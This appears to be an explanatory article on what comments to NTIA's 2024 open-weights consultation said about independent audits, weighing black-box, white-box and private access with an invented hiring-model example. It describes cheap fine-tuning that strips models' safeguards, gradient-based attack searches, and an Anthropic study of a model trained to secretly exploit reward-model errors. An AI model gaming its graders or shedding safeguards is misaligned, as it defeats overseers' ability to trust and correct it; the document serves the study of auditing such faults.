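# What submissions to NTIA's 2024 open-weights consultation said about independent auditing

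## The 2024 consultation and its questions about auditing

In a US government consultation in early 2024, some commenters said outsiders cannot check a powerful AI model properly unless its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, are public. Others said a developer can give auditors the access they need without publishing the weights. Both groups were discussing independent audits, which are assessments of a model, or of its developer's safety claims, by someone other than the developer.

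The consultation began with Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to send the president a report with policy recommendations. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, did this work. The consultation had to cover the risks that arise when people fine-tune such models or remove their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, including AI safety research, and the voluntary, regulatory and international mechanisms that might manage both. Section 4.6 doesn't mention audits; NTIA added that topic in the questions it wrote. The order is no longer in force, according to its entry in AGORA,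 a database of AI policy documents (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

NTIA (2023) opened its public engagement on 13 December 2023 at an event of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit. The formal request for comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, on 26 February 2024, under docket number NTIA-2023-0009, with a deadline of 27 March. In April, NTIA (2024) announced that it had received 332 written comments, which are public on Regulations.gov. NTIA's July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended monitoring such models and not restricting them for the time being. It also mentions two public events without naming them, probably the December launch and a discussion on 21 March at the Center for Strategic and International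 Studies, a Washington think tank. The Open Source Initiative's *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI* describes one of the consultation's listening sessions, a two-hour meeting that CDT organised for civil society groups.

### Weights, access and marginal risk

An AI model uses a long series of numbers, called weights, to calculate an output from an input such as a typed question. To train the model, developers run it on many examples while a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the model behaves roughly as they want. Someone who has the finished weights can skip this training, as NTIA (2024) pointed out in the press release that launched the request. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a new language, but it can also remove the developer's safeguards.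 NTIA cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download; NTIA calls it an "open foundation model". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a website or a programming interface (API). Publishing weights is hard to undo because people who have downloaded them can copy and share them. They can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see or stop what they do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) also separates open from closed models by whether their weights are widely available, and calls this dichotomy "reductive, but useful".

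The executive order covered only "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA conceded that many capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and so fell outside its report's scope. Size was already a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

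Many arrangements fall between open and closed. A developer can release a model in stages, or publish the weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Commenters as different as Google and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, described openness to NTIA as a gradient or a spectrum. Weights are also only one component of a model, alongside the training data, the code and the documentation. *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), a study of the consultation, points out that Meta published the weights of Llama 2 but did not fully describe its training data. An auditor of an open-weight model may therefore still lack material that the audit needs.

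Black-box access, the most limited kind, lets auditors only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access gives them the weights, so they can also inspect the model's internal workings and modify it. Both terms describe the depth of access, not how many people have it. Under structured access, the developer or a government decides who may do what with a model. NTIA gave the example of providing weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public. Those researchers would have white-box access, while everyone else would have only black-box access.

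The consultation refers throughout to marginal risks and benefits, meaning those that open weights add to what closed models and older technologies already bring. In *National Security and Open Weight Models*, his remarks as head of NTIA at the March event, Alan Davidson (2024) listed the focus on marginal risks and benefits among the things the agency had already learned. NTIA's report counts a risk or benefit as marginal if it differs in size between open-weight and closed models, is greater than that from smaller models or other technologies such as search engines, and comes from future releases, beyond those from models already in circulation. The last condition matters mainly for decisions about restricting weights, since a restriction can do little about weights that people have already downloaded.

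### The questions that bore on auditing

NTIA posed nine numbered questions with sub-questions, 52 in all by Aaronson's count. Auditing had no heading of its own, but five of the nine questions included parts that bear on it. The question numbers below are those used in the Federal Register.

| Question | What NTIA asked |
|---|---|
| 1(d) and 1(d)(i) | Whether some forms of access bring more benefit or less risk than others, and whether any promising new form could strike a better balance |
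| 3(b) | How widely available weights can improve the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI, and public preparedness for its risks |
| 4 | Which other components would change the risks or benefits if they were widely available too |
| 5(a) | Which evaluations can help determine the risks or benefits of making a model's weights widely available |
| 5(f) | Which components must be accessible, and to which people, before anyone can "analyze, evaluate, certify, or red-team" a model |
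| 5(g) | How to test or verify weights, and what methods exist to audit weights or whole models |
| 7(j) | Whether particular people or organisations should or should not have access to open-weight models |

In Question 5(f), the most direct, NTIA asked which components of a model need to be available, and to whom, for evaluation or red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its failures). A commenter could consistently answer "the weights" to the first part and "vetted auditors only" to the second. NTIA also asked commenters to name specific evaluations and the component each one requires. A full answer would therefore have covered each kind of test separately, because testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests may require different access from studying its internal workings.

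Question 5(g) is worded more loosely. To "test or verify" weights might mean either of two tasks, which use different methods: confirming that a file of weights is the one the developer says it is, or using the weights to find out how the model behaves.

The wording of question 3 probably did more to blur the dispute. NTIA asked for the benefits of models with widely available weights "as compared to fully closed models". Suppose an auditor needs the weights to run some valuable test. Compared with a fully closed model, the test's whole value counts as a benefit of open weights. But a developer could keep a model closed and still show the weights to selected auditors. Compared with that arrangement, publishing the weights adds only the benefit of letting everyone else examine them too. A commenter answering 3(b) could therefore make a sound case for deep access and present it as a case for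 public weights.

NTIA left room for commenters to propose a middle ground, private access for auditors, but did not list it among the forms of access in question 1(d). Those were web applications, APIs, local hosting and edge deployment (running a model on a device such as a phone). A commenter who favoured private access had to propose it as a "promising" new form under 1(d)(i). Question 7(j) was about who should have access, but it was an awkward place for the proposal because NTIA worded it to be about open-weight models, which by the agency's own definition anyone can download.

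The request was not neutral on this point either. In the background section, before the questions, NTIA wrote that open models could allow more transparency and "greater oversight by technical experts, researchers, academics, and those from the security community", citing a Stanford policy brief. NTIA thus linked wider access to better scrutiny without mentioning that one could exist without the other. In the next paragraph, it listed "failures of effective oversight" and a lack of clear accountability among the risks of open weights. The two passages are compatible because they concern different kinds of oversight. Public weights may make it easier for experts to examine a model but harder for its developer to monitor what users do with it. Comments that mention oversight or accountability only in general terms can refer to either kind.

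### What the comments are evidence of

After removing duplicates, Aaronson counted 326 distinct comments. Individuals sent 241 of them, firms 30, think tanks and university or research groups 25, non-profits and charities 17, and trade associations 9, and 4 fitted no category. Of the individuals, 81 gave no name, though some gave a profession, such as artist or high school teacher. A few people sent tweets or artwork. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives a total of 362 comments, and NTIA gives 332.

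These people and organisations chose to comment, and only those who had heard about the request could do so. Aaronson found only two speeches by NTIA's head that publicised it before the deadline, one of them six days before. She concluded that the commenters were not a representative sample and that most of those who gave their names had a direct stake in the outcome. Similar patterns appear outside NTIA and AI. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of 42.3 million comments on proposed US regulations, found that commenters bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time and that those with different interests argue about different issues.

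Some commenters had a commercial stake in the consultation. Meta, which released the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI, which sold access to models whose weights it did not release, both commented. Commercial interest did not determine everything a company said. OpenAI defended its closed releases but also supported the open-source ecosystem and pointed to models whose weights it had published. Others had an institutional stake. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argued that developers must stay free to release open weights partly because such models help in building safety benchmarks, which is the consortium's own work. Its AI safety group included developers of both open and closed models.

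Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI has Overwhelming Support*, a newsletter post by the policy analyst Dean Ball, who had himself submitted a comment, describes using two language models to estimate how many of the comments supported open models. Both estimated that roughly 80% were broadly in favour. Ball did not check the figure by hand, and his own impression was nearer 70%. Either figure may describe the comments fairly, but neither measures public opinion. A 2023 YouGov poll that Aaronson cites found much less support. Of the 1,128 people asked whether developers should open-source powerful AI models, 23% were in favour, 47% were against and 30% did not know. The pollsters had first presented arguments on both sides, including one about biological weapons, which may have influenced some answers.

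A tally of this kind is even less informative about auditing. A commenter can favour open models because they are cheap, or because they weaken large companies, and have no view on audits. NTIA told commenters that they need not answer every question, and according to Aaronson most answered only one or two; Databricks, a data and AI company, was among the few that answered them all. Not answering 5(f) therefore cannot be counted as agreement with anyone. Comments also do not correspond one-to-one with opinions. The Open Source Initiative, for example, joined a letter that CDT and Mozilla had drafted for a group of organisations, and then sent its own.

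The endnotes of the July report are a quicker way to sample the comments, since they quote dozens of them. (Aaronson overlooks these notes when she says that NTIA included no details of the public response, although her complaint that the agency did not summarise the comments is fair.) But NTIA chose the quotations to illustrate points in its text, and often marked them as examples with the words "See, e.g.". It quoted 17 comments, about one in twenty of those it received, to support its statement that commenters generally agreed on a marginal-risk analysis. It did not say how many of the others agreed, disagreed or did not address the question. In the passage headed "Auditing and Accountability", NTIA cited only one public comment, from Anthony Barrett, and the words it quoted are about how easily users can remove safeguards from models with public weights.

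## Whether a thorough audit needs a model's weights

Commenters who thought auditors need the weights argued, roughly, that some of a model's faults do not show in its outputs, or show only in response to inputs nobody has thought to try. An auditor with the weights can look for those faults directly, they said, while an auditor with only the outputs will miss them. The argument applies whether or not the weights are public.

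The premises don't fully support the conclusion that a thorough audit needs a model's weights. They show that an auditor without the weights may miss a fault, but only experiments can measure how often that happens. Some tests that commenters used to illustrate the need for weights can also be run with more access than seeing outputs but less than holding the weights.

CDT (2024) set out the argument in detail, relying on *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues released in January 2024. The Open Source Initiative (2024) and the other signatories of the joint letter quoted the same paper's statement that white-box access lets an auditor "perform stronger attacks, more thoroughly interpret models, and conduct fine-tuning". An attack here is an input designed to make the model misbehave.

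### What outputs can hide

In a black-box audit, the auditor either runs a prepared set of test inputs or searches for inputs that lead to harmful outputs. CDT objected that this finds a problem only if someone already has a reliable test for it or the search happens to come across it. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a model's answers a great deal, which makes a finding hard to reproduce and even harder to trace to a cause the developer could fix. CDT added that many of the larger models combine several "expert" models, so an auditor who cannot see these parts might test one thoroughly and overlook the others without knowing it.

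CDT's main example was a March 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues that compared how language models respond to African American English and Standard American English. Models that showed no overt racial bias still made harsher judgements about speakers of African American English, and GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in that dialect. This hidden bias was greater in larger models. Training on human feedback could reduce it, but could also teach a model to conceal overt bias while the hidden bias remained.

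This is good evidence that ordinary testing can miss a serious fault. It is weaker evidence that auditors need the weights, because Hofmann and colleagues found the bias in GPT-4 without them. The bias showed in the outputs once someone thought to vary the dialect. However, the researchers could not run all their tests on GPT-4. One test compared the probabilities that a model gives to a list of adjectives, but OpenAI's API returned probabilities only for the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words). Another used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, which the API also gave them no way to compute. OpenAI could have provided both the probabilities and the perplexity without releasing the weights. The limit was in the access that OpenAI offered at the time, although CDT presented the case as a limit of closed models in general.

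### What the weights add

An auditor who has a model's weights must still run the model and measure what happens inside it, because nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code. CDT conceded this difference when it compared open models with open-source software, where many readers can find errors by looking through the code.

As a model processes an input, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it produces an output. An auditor with the weights can record these numbers and check whether they carry some piece of information, such as a person's gender. In Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024), the company credited open models with advancing this kind of work. One of its examples was a method for reducing gender bias in the embeddings of BERT, an open language model that Google had released in 2018. (Embeddings are the lists of numbers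 with which a model represents text.)

The weights also let an auditor calculate gradients, which measure how much a small change in each part of the input would change the output. CDT said an auditor can use gradients to find out which words in a prompt, or which areas of an image, contributed most to a decision. It added that using gradients to search for an input that makes the model fail is more efficient than trial and error. CDT acknowledged that this works less well for language models than for image models. One likely reason is that an auditor can alter a pixel by a tiny amount but can only change a word by replacing it.

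Some of the other methods that CDT credited to white-box access do not strictly require it. In rejection sampling, for example, the auditor generates many outputs and keeps those that meet some criterion. Having the weights may make this cheaper, but anyone with an API account and enough money can do it.

Google was writing about safety research in general, not audits of a particular model, and an auditor can't tell whether Gemini is safe by showing that a method works on BERT. Research on open models can still help with closed ones. CDT cited Andy Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 used Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, to find attacks that they could then try on GPT-4. An auditor who tries such an attack on a closed model finds a real fault if it works, but learns little if it fails, because the model may have different faults.

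Auditors can also fine-tune a model to see what it might do after someone else has modified it. Before releasing the weights of its Gemma models, Google used adversarial fine-tuning to estimate the "upper bounds" of their behaviour. It also warned that better prompting, additional software or fine-tuning can significantly improve a model's abilities, so an assessment made today may be out of date in a year.

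But fine-tuning does not always require the weights. CDT cited a 2023 experiment in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, using its weights, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the API. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 harmful instructions and responses largely undermined both models' safeguards. They also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful responses after fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets, which is useful to know when auditing a product that businesses customise. However, a developer may not offer fine-tuning through its API, or may reject an auditor's data.

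A more practical advantage of having the weights is that the model stays the same. Hugging Face (2024), which runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, pointed out that a provider can change the model behind an API at any time. The provider may also automatically edit users' prompts or process the outputs without disclosing enough detail for a tester to account for it. Because test results can depend on such small details, an auditor who gets a different score in June than in March may not know whether the model or the test changed. With saved weights, the auditor can repeat the March test exactly.

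An auditor can't tell from the saved file alone whether the developer's product still uses that version, or what the filters and hidden instructions around the model do. Hugging Face complained that developers sometimes report results for versions other than the ones they deploy. An auditor has to test the product to find out how it works for its users.

According to the Open Source Initiative's summaries, two other comments took the same side. EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models, argued that openness lets people study a model's internal behaviour while it is in use, and examine its training process, especially its training data, for signs that it would be unsafe for a particular purpose. IBM, as summarised, argued more generally that open innovation makes AI safer and more transparent.

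Hugging Face was more careful than most about what access each test requires. It wrote that tests for memorised training text, hidden bias and data contamination (test questions the model has seen in training) need "varying levels of access", from output probabilities to activations. The table below lists the level of access needed for each test described so far.

| Test | Least access that is enough |
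|---|---|
| Comparing answers to paired prompts, as in the dialect study | Outputs |
| Comparing the probabilities of a whole list of words | Full output probabilities |
| Checking whether fine-tuning weakens the safeguards | A fine-tuning service, if the developer allows the test |
| Repeating a test on an identical model | A version that the developer has agreed to keep unchanged, or the weights |
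| Measuring energy use | The ability to run the model on known hardware |
| Using gradients to search for failures | Gradients, which in practice usually means the weights |
| Recording or altering activations | Activations, which in practice usually means the weights |

Only the last two rows come close to requiring the weights. For most of the others, having the weights lets the auditor work without the developer's cooperation, which is a different advantage from seeing more deeply into the model.

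### An invented audit of a hiring model

Suppose an auditor is examining a model that reads CVs and recommends whom to invite to an interview. (The case and all its numbers are invented.) The auditor writes 1,000 CVs and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a name more common among white Americans and the other a name more common among Black Americans.

The model recommends inviting both applicants in 380 pairs, neither in 500, only the applicant with the white-sounding name in 90, and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 30. It therefore recommends inviting 47% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 41% of those with Black-sounding names. If names made no difference, the 120 pairs with differing recommendations should have divided about evenly, and a split of 90 to 30 would almost never happen by chance. The outputs alone are enough to establish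 that the name affects the recommendation, and by how much for CVs like these.

Testing a model without its weights is enough for many purposes. A regulator does not need to know how a model discriminates to prohibit its use. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation that submitted a joint comment with three other groups, cited a test of this kind. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's GPT, a closed model, showed racial bias when it was used to assess job applicants.

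The invented test could miss other biases, however, because the auditor varied only the names. If the model also marked applicants down for belonging to the alumni club of a historically Black university, the test could not detect it, because none of the 1,000 CVs mentions such a club.

With access to the weights, the auditor records the model's activations as it reads the CVs and finds a pattern that distinguishes the two groups of names 96% of the time. This shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so the auditor removes the pattern and runs the 1,000 pairs again. The invitation rates are now 45% and 44%, which means that most of the gap depended on the pattern. The auditor then searches a large collection of CVs for other text that produces the same pattern and finds the alumni clubs. In 500 new pairs that differ only in whether the CV lists a club, the model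 invites 46% of applicants without one and 37% of those with one.

The auditor used the weights to work out where to look. The test that settled the matter, on 500 new pairs, was another test of outputs, and an auditor without the weights could have run it after thinking of alumni clubs. In a case like this one, the advantage of white-box access is probably that the auditor depends less on guessing correctly.

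The developer now adjusts the model, and the gap between the two groups of names falls to one percentage point. The auditor fine-tunes the adjusted model on 300 ordinary CVs, as a new client might, and the gap returns to five points. The adjustment suppressed the behaviour without removing it, so a client could bring it back by accident.

None of these tests explains why the model learned to treat the names differently. For that the auditor needs the training data, which here is 40,000 old applications labelled with human recruiters' decisions. Among equally qualified applicants, the recruiters had invited 38% of those with white-sounding names and 31% of those with Black-sounding names, so the model had probably learned to imitate them. To confirm this, the developer would have to correct the labels, retrain the model and see whether the gap disappears. If the labels had been fair but the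 data had contained very few Black applicants, the developer might have needed to collect more data instead.

### What commenters wanted besides the weights

The ACLU and its co-signers described two real systems whose bias came from their training data. The US Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. The tool's developers used data on rearrests and returns to custody, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. A county in Pennsylvania used an algorithm to score families for child welfare investigations. Its data came from government databases, in which families who have more contact with public agencies are over-represented, whether or not their children are at greater risk. The ACLU wrote that the training data, the data from actual use, the weights and information about the design were all "integral" to assessing these systems.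 Both examples show that a developer can introduce a bias by choosing what to measure, before there are any weights to inspect. But these systems are much simpler than a foundation model, so they don't show how easily an auditor could trace a bias through billions of weights.

Sometimes an investigator needs only the data. CDT cited David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, who in 2023 found child sexual abuse material in LAION, a dataset developers have used for both open and closed models. He could do this because the dataset was public.

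Hugging Face strongly supported open weights, but its description of "maximally open" systems also included training data and the evaluation protocol. It wrote that such systems help people identify flaws and biases. An evaluation protocol sets out how to run and score a test, and without it two auditors can get different results from the same model. Hugging Face also warned that poor documentation makes openness less effective, and it called datasets "often the most practical artifact of study" for understanding a model's risks and limitations. It did not insist that developers publish every dataset in full. With managed access or a tool for searching the data, auditors can answer some questions about where the data came from and whose privacy it affects.

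In its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024), the cross-sector AI Policy and Governance Working Group criticised the consultation more directly. It wrote that the focus on the term "model weights" might be misleading because it draws attention away from the other processes and data flows on which a system in use depends. In discussing innovation rather than audits, it also wrote that people can best realise the benefits of open models if training data is available too. The group argued that transparency alone is not enough for accountability, and it wanted the government to encourage independent auditing, for example by funding research or by requiring outside evaluation of the AI systems it buys. This argument is reasonable because access to weights does not guarantee audits. Auditors also need money for computers to run the weights and staff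 to study them.

The ACLU and its co-signers saw audits as a way to protect people's access to jobs, housing, credit and public services. They wanted independent third parties to audit a system under realistic conditions, both before anyone uses it and regularly afterwards. They also wanted auditors to consider how well the system's operators are likely to be trained, and to consult the communities it affects. Much of what such an audit would examine lies outside the model. For example, neither the weights nor the training data will show whether recruiters treat a model's score as final when its developer meant it as a suggestion.

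The same groups distrusted the word "open" and quoted David Gray Widder and colleagues, who had written that some supposedly open systems offer little more than an API or a model to download, a practice that critics call "openwashing". The ACLU and its co-signers therefore asked that any discussion of openness specify which components are available and whether people can examine, reuse or build on them. They also opposed exempting open models from regulation. They argued that an employer that uses an open model to assess applicants should still have to audit it and let independent third parties do so, because an open model can discriminate just as a closed one can.

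According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, MLCommons wanted standard benchmarks for both open and closed models. It argued that open weights, together with open data and code, help people understand what a safety benchmark measures. Once a benchmark exists, an evaluator can usually run it on a closed model through an API. This is shallower than a white-box audit, but it covers models whose developers will not share the weights. NTIA eventually concluded that weights are necessary for most useful testing but insufficient for more exhaustive testing. That position fits most of these comments, although "necessary" is stronger than the dialect study or the paired CVs justify.

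### An experiment with different levels of access

CDT had to argue from cases in which researchers happened to have more access to some models than to others. A better test is to give several auditors the same model and vary what they can see. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a language model they had trained to have a hidden objective. The model learned about errors in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and then learned to exploit some of those errors. As a result, it tended to do what it had learned these graders rate highly, including things its training had never rewarded.

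Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the objective. Their techniques included inspecting the model's activations, attacking it through its inputs, and analyzing the training data. The fourth team could use the model only through an API, had no training data, and did not discover the objective.

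This result supports the claim that auditors with only black-box access can miss a serious fault that others find. It is weak evidence of how often they would, since only one team worked under those conditions. It also does not show that the weights made the difference, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well. Separating the two effects would require adding one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

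## Whether the weights must be public or auditors can be given private access

The three teams that succeeded in Anthropic's auditing experiment had the weights of a model that the public could not download, so auditors can have white-box access without the weights being published. But Anthropic also decided who took part and how much each team could see, and a developer that expected embarrassing results might decide differently. Publishing the weights takes that decision away from the developer, but it also gives the model to everyone else, including people who want to misuse it.

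### The case for publishing the weights

On 25 March 2024, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent the Secretary of Commerce a letter that CDT and Mozilla had drafted, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The signatories wrote that open models make it easier for regulators and civil society to check whether AI systems comply with laws protecting civil rights, privacy, consumers and workers. They also wrote that researchers and journalists can use open models to audit how AI affects different demographic groups. Private access would be less useful to journalists, because a developer that picks its own auditors has little reason to pick a reporter, and a reporter who had to keep the results confidential could not publish them.

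The paper by Casper and colleagues that the signatories quoted supports the claim that deep access improves audits, but it doesn't show that the access must be public. Casper and colleagues also discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards that would let auditors have white-box access with little security risk.

Rishi Bommasani and 20 other researchers, writing in a personal capacity, made a similar argument in a comment published by Stanford HAI (2024). They said that public weights let outside researchers, auditors and journalists investigate models more deeply, and that broader scrutiny, including by underrepresented groups, reveals concerns that developers miss. Seven of the 21 also signed the letter, so the comment and the letter are not independent support for the argument. For the claim about broader scrutiny, they cited a 2019 study by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, one of the signers,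 and Joy Buolamwini, about the effect of publicly naming companies whose commercial AI products had given biased results. The study is good evidence that critics whom a company did not choose can find faults it had missed, but these critics did so without the weights, by testing only the outputs of closed face-analysis services.

The Stanford HAI group also pointed to the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers of major open models were more transparent than developers of closed ones on 9 of 13 dimensions. This may only mean that companies willing to publish weights are also willing to publish other information. The group conceded that publishing weights alone does not guarantee transparency about data sources, working conditions or the people a model affects.

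Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, connected openness with contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision that an AI model has made about them. To do so, a person's lawyer may need to know about the model's methods, criteria, code or data. Giving access only to vetted researchers would probably exclude a rejected tenant and her lawyer. Trivedi and Meysenburg also expected successful open models to push closed developers to disclose more about their data, training and safeguards, though they called this effect theoretical.

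Two trade associations made shorter versions of the argument in passages that NTIA quoted. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote that feedback from a broad community of researchers and users can help find bugs, biases and safety problems that might otherwise go unnoticed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote that open models are easier to understand and test. IBM wanted "diverse stakeholders" to be able to examine models, and said that their evaluations would be severely limited without "deep access", including the weights. Publishing the weights is the only one of the usual arrangements that gives deep access to a wide range of people, because a public API withholds the weights and a private audit shows them to only a few auditors.

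The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) went further in a May 2024 response that NTIA quoted. It judged that responsibly developed open models are likely to be less susceptible to harm and misuse, on the whole, than "models that cannot be publicly audited". The passage is mainly about harms that the organisation using a model wants to avoid, such as a security flaw in a model that runs in critical infrastructure. Such an organisation will act on an auditor's findings, but someone who wants to misuse the model will not. In the passage NTIA quoted, CISA gave no reason why a confidential audit would be worse than a public one.

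EleutherAI, a non-profit developer of open models, gave a more concrete example. It told NTIA that open models help even researchers at companies like Google, and quoted a study of how language models memorise their training data, which can be harmful if the data includes personal information. Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues wrote in the study that their research would have been impossible without EleutherAI's public release of its GPT-Neo models and their training dataset. This supports publishing the data at least as much as publishing the weights.

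### The case for private access

Anthony Barrett, an AI risk researcher, answered the second half of NTIA's Question 5(f), about who needs access. He wrote that publishing weights is not necessarily the best way to support broad independent evaluation, and that "safe and protected independent researcher access" can achieve the same benefits. NTIA quoted this passage.

Commenters who opposed publication objected mainly that it cannot be undone and that users can remove the safeguards. Withers (2024) made both points in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued that once weights are widely available, the other forms of access a developer offers make little difference to the risk. A developer can therefore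 move from private access to publication, but not back.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study each version before the next came out, and it published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) said open weights had helped academics study the internals of models. But it defended keeping its best models closed, arguing that this had allowed it to detect and disrupt state-affiliated hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not monitor them.

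This is evidence about overseeing users rather than auditing a model. OpenAI proposed that developers of the most expensive models assess the risk of catastrophe themselves, and it supported the US government's AI Safety Institute. It did not propose showing its weights to outside auditors. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) made two main recommendations: to improve forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. A government could do both without giving auditors any more access than a website provides.

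The term "structured access" can hide this gap. NTIA's example was giving the weights to vetted researchers. Those researchers could run every test in the previous section that depends on the weights. The Transformative Futures Institute, which NTIA also quoted, gave the example of APIs through which developers serve many users while blocking misuse and continually evaluating safety. In that arrangement, the developer does much of the evaluating, and outsiders see what the API returns.

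According to NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a structured access regime could limit who may perform tasks such as running a model, fine-tuning it and building it into other applications. An auditor who may run a model but not fine-tune it cannot check whether fine-tuning weakens the safeguards. NTIA also listed limits on access to APIs and websites among the possible restrictions, and these could make even black-box audits harder.

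### Whether more people find more faults

Supporters of publishing weights often compared it to open-source software. Trivedi and Meysenburg wrote that independent researchers examine open-source code, report vulnerabilities to its developers and wait for a patch, and that someone else can write the patch if the original developers have lost interest.

Withers accepted this account of software but doubted that it applies to model weights. He argued that isolating a particular bug or backdoor in weights is impractical because nobody can read them like source code, and that reliably fixing a weakness is hard even when researchers have broadly characterised it. He added that much of the danger comes from people misusing a model that works as intended, which patches cannot fix. The difficulty of finding and fixing flaws reduces the value of any white-box audit, whether it is done by the public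 or by five people under contract. Only the point about misuse favours private access. Withers also listed in-depth research and evaluation among the benefits of public weights, and noted that white-box access seems to have helped researchers discover particularly strong attacks.

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, made a case for both widely accessible weights and structured access, and NTIA quoted the two arguments in separate endnotes. On page 3 of its comment, RAND wrote that accessible weights help people uncover vulnerabilities, biases and potentially dangerous capabilities. It argued that "a wider set of eyes" makes it more likely that someone will notice what the original developers overlooked, as happens with open-source software. RAND said this scrutiny helps make AI secure, fair and consistent with society's values, and it emphasised detecting biases,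 which can otherwise worsen social inequalities. On page 4, it offered structured access as an alternative that can give users "many of the benefits" of widely accessible weights while reducing some of the risks.

These statements are consistent, but "many" leaves room for exceptions, and structured access is most likely to lose the benefit of having more people examine the model. How much it loses depends on who would have looked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has one hidden fault and five vetted auditors each have a 30% chance of finding it. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If the developer instead publishes the weights and 200 outsiders each have a 1% chance, it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. With only 50 outsiders, it falls to about 40%. But if the five auditors use the same method, and so all find the fault or all miss it,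 their chance is only 30%.

Publishing the weights therefore works well when many people examine the model, and private access works well when the auditors are skilled and differ from one another. Either condition may not hold. Trivedi and Meysenburg acknowledged that open-source projects have long struggled to find volunteers for maintenance, and Withers pointed out that the largest models are impractical to run on consumer hardware. A developer choosing five auditors may well choose people who think the way it does.

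### Who can refuse an audit

A developer can refuse a private audit, or agree to one and then limit it. It might provide an old version of the model, allow two weeks when the auditor needs ten, or reserve the right to approve the report. Suppose the auditor of the invented hiring model in the previous section had signed such a contract. The developer could fix the problem with names and ask the auditor to leave out the problem with alumni clubs. If the weights were public, another researcher could find the omitted problem without anyone's permission. She could also check the first auditor's work, which matters if the developer paid for it. In a passage that NTIA quoted, Hugging Face similarly said that researchers need shared models to validate one another's findings.

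Supporters of private access can reply that a government, rather than the developer, could choose the auditors and forbid such clauses. This answers much of the objection, although auditors would then depend on the government's judgement of who is a suitable critic. The expense of providing access would also remain. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told NTIA that many academics lack the time, money and infrastructure to set up and maintain an API. It was writing about biological design tools, most of which come from university laboratories. For such a laboratory, publishing the weights may be the only affordable way to let outsiders examine a model.

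Letting companies publish weights does not help auditors examine the models that companies keep closed, which in 2024 included many of the most capable. According to NTIA, the Center for AI Policy estimated in its full comment that open models were about a year and a half behind the best closed ones. Unlearn.AI, a company that also commented, estimated the gap at six months to a year. Outsiders who relied on public weights were therefore studying abilities that closed models had already had for some time. Trivedi and Meysenburg seem to have recognised this limit, since they wanted common rules on transparency and accountability for all foundation models, however open. NTIA later called for audits of closed models too.

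Another limit of relying on public weights is that the public can examine them only after release, when it is too late to withdraw them. OpenAI argued that before publishing weights, a developer should test how a malicious user might modify the model, including by fine-tuning it. If the developer wants an outsider to do this testing or confirm the results, the outsider needs private white-box access. Private audits are therefore useful even to a company that intends to publish everything. The table below compares the main arrangements.

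| Arrangement | Depth of access | Who chooses the auditors | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public website or API | Mostly outputs | Nobody, but the developer can close accounts | No |
| Private audit by agreement | Whatever the developer grants, up to the weights and data | The developer, or someone it accepts | Yes |
| Private audit that the law requires | Whatever the law specifies | Whoever the law names | Yes |
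| Public weights | The weights, often without the training data | Nobody | No |

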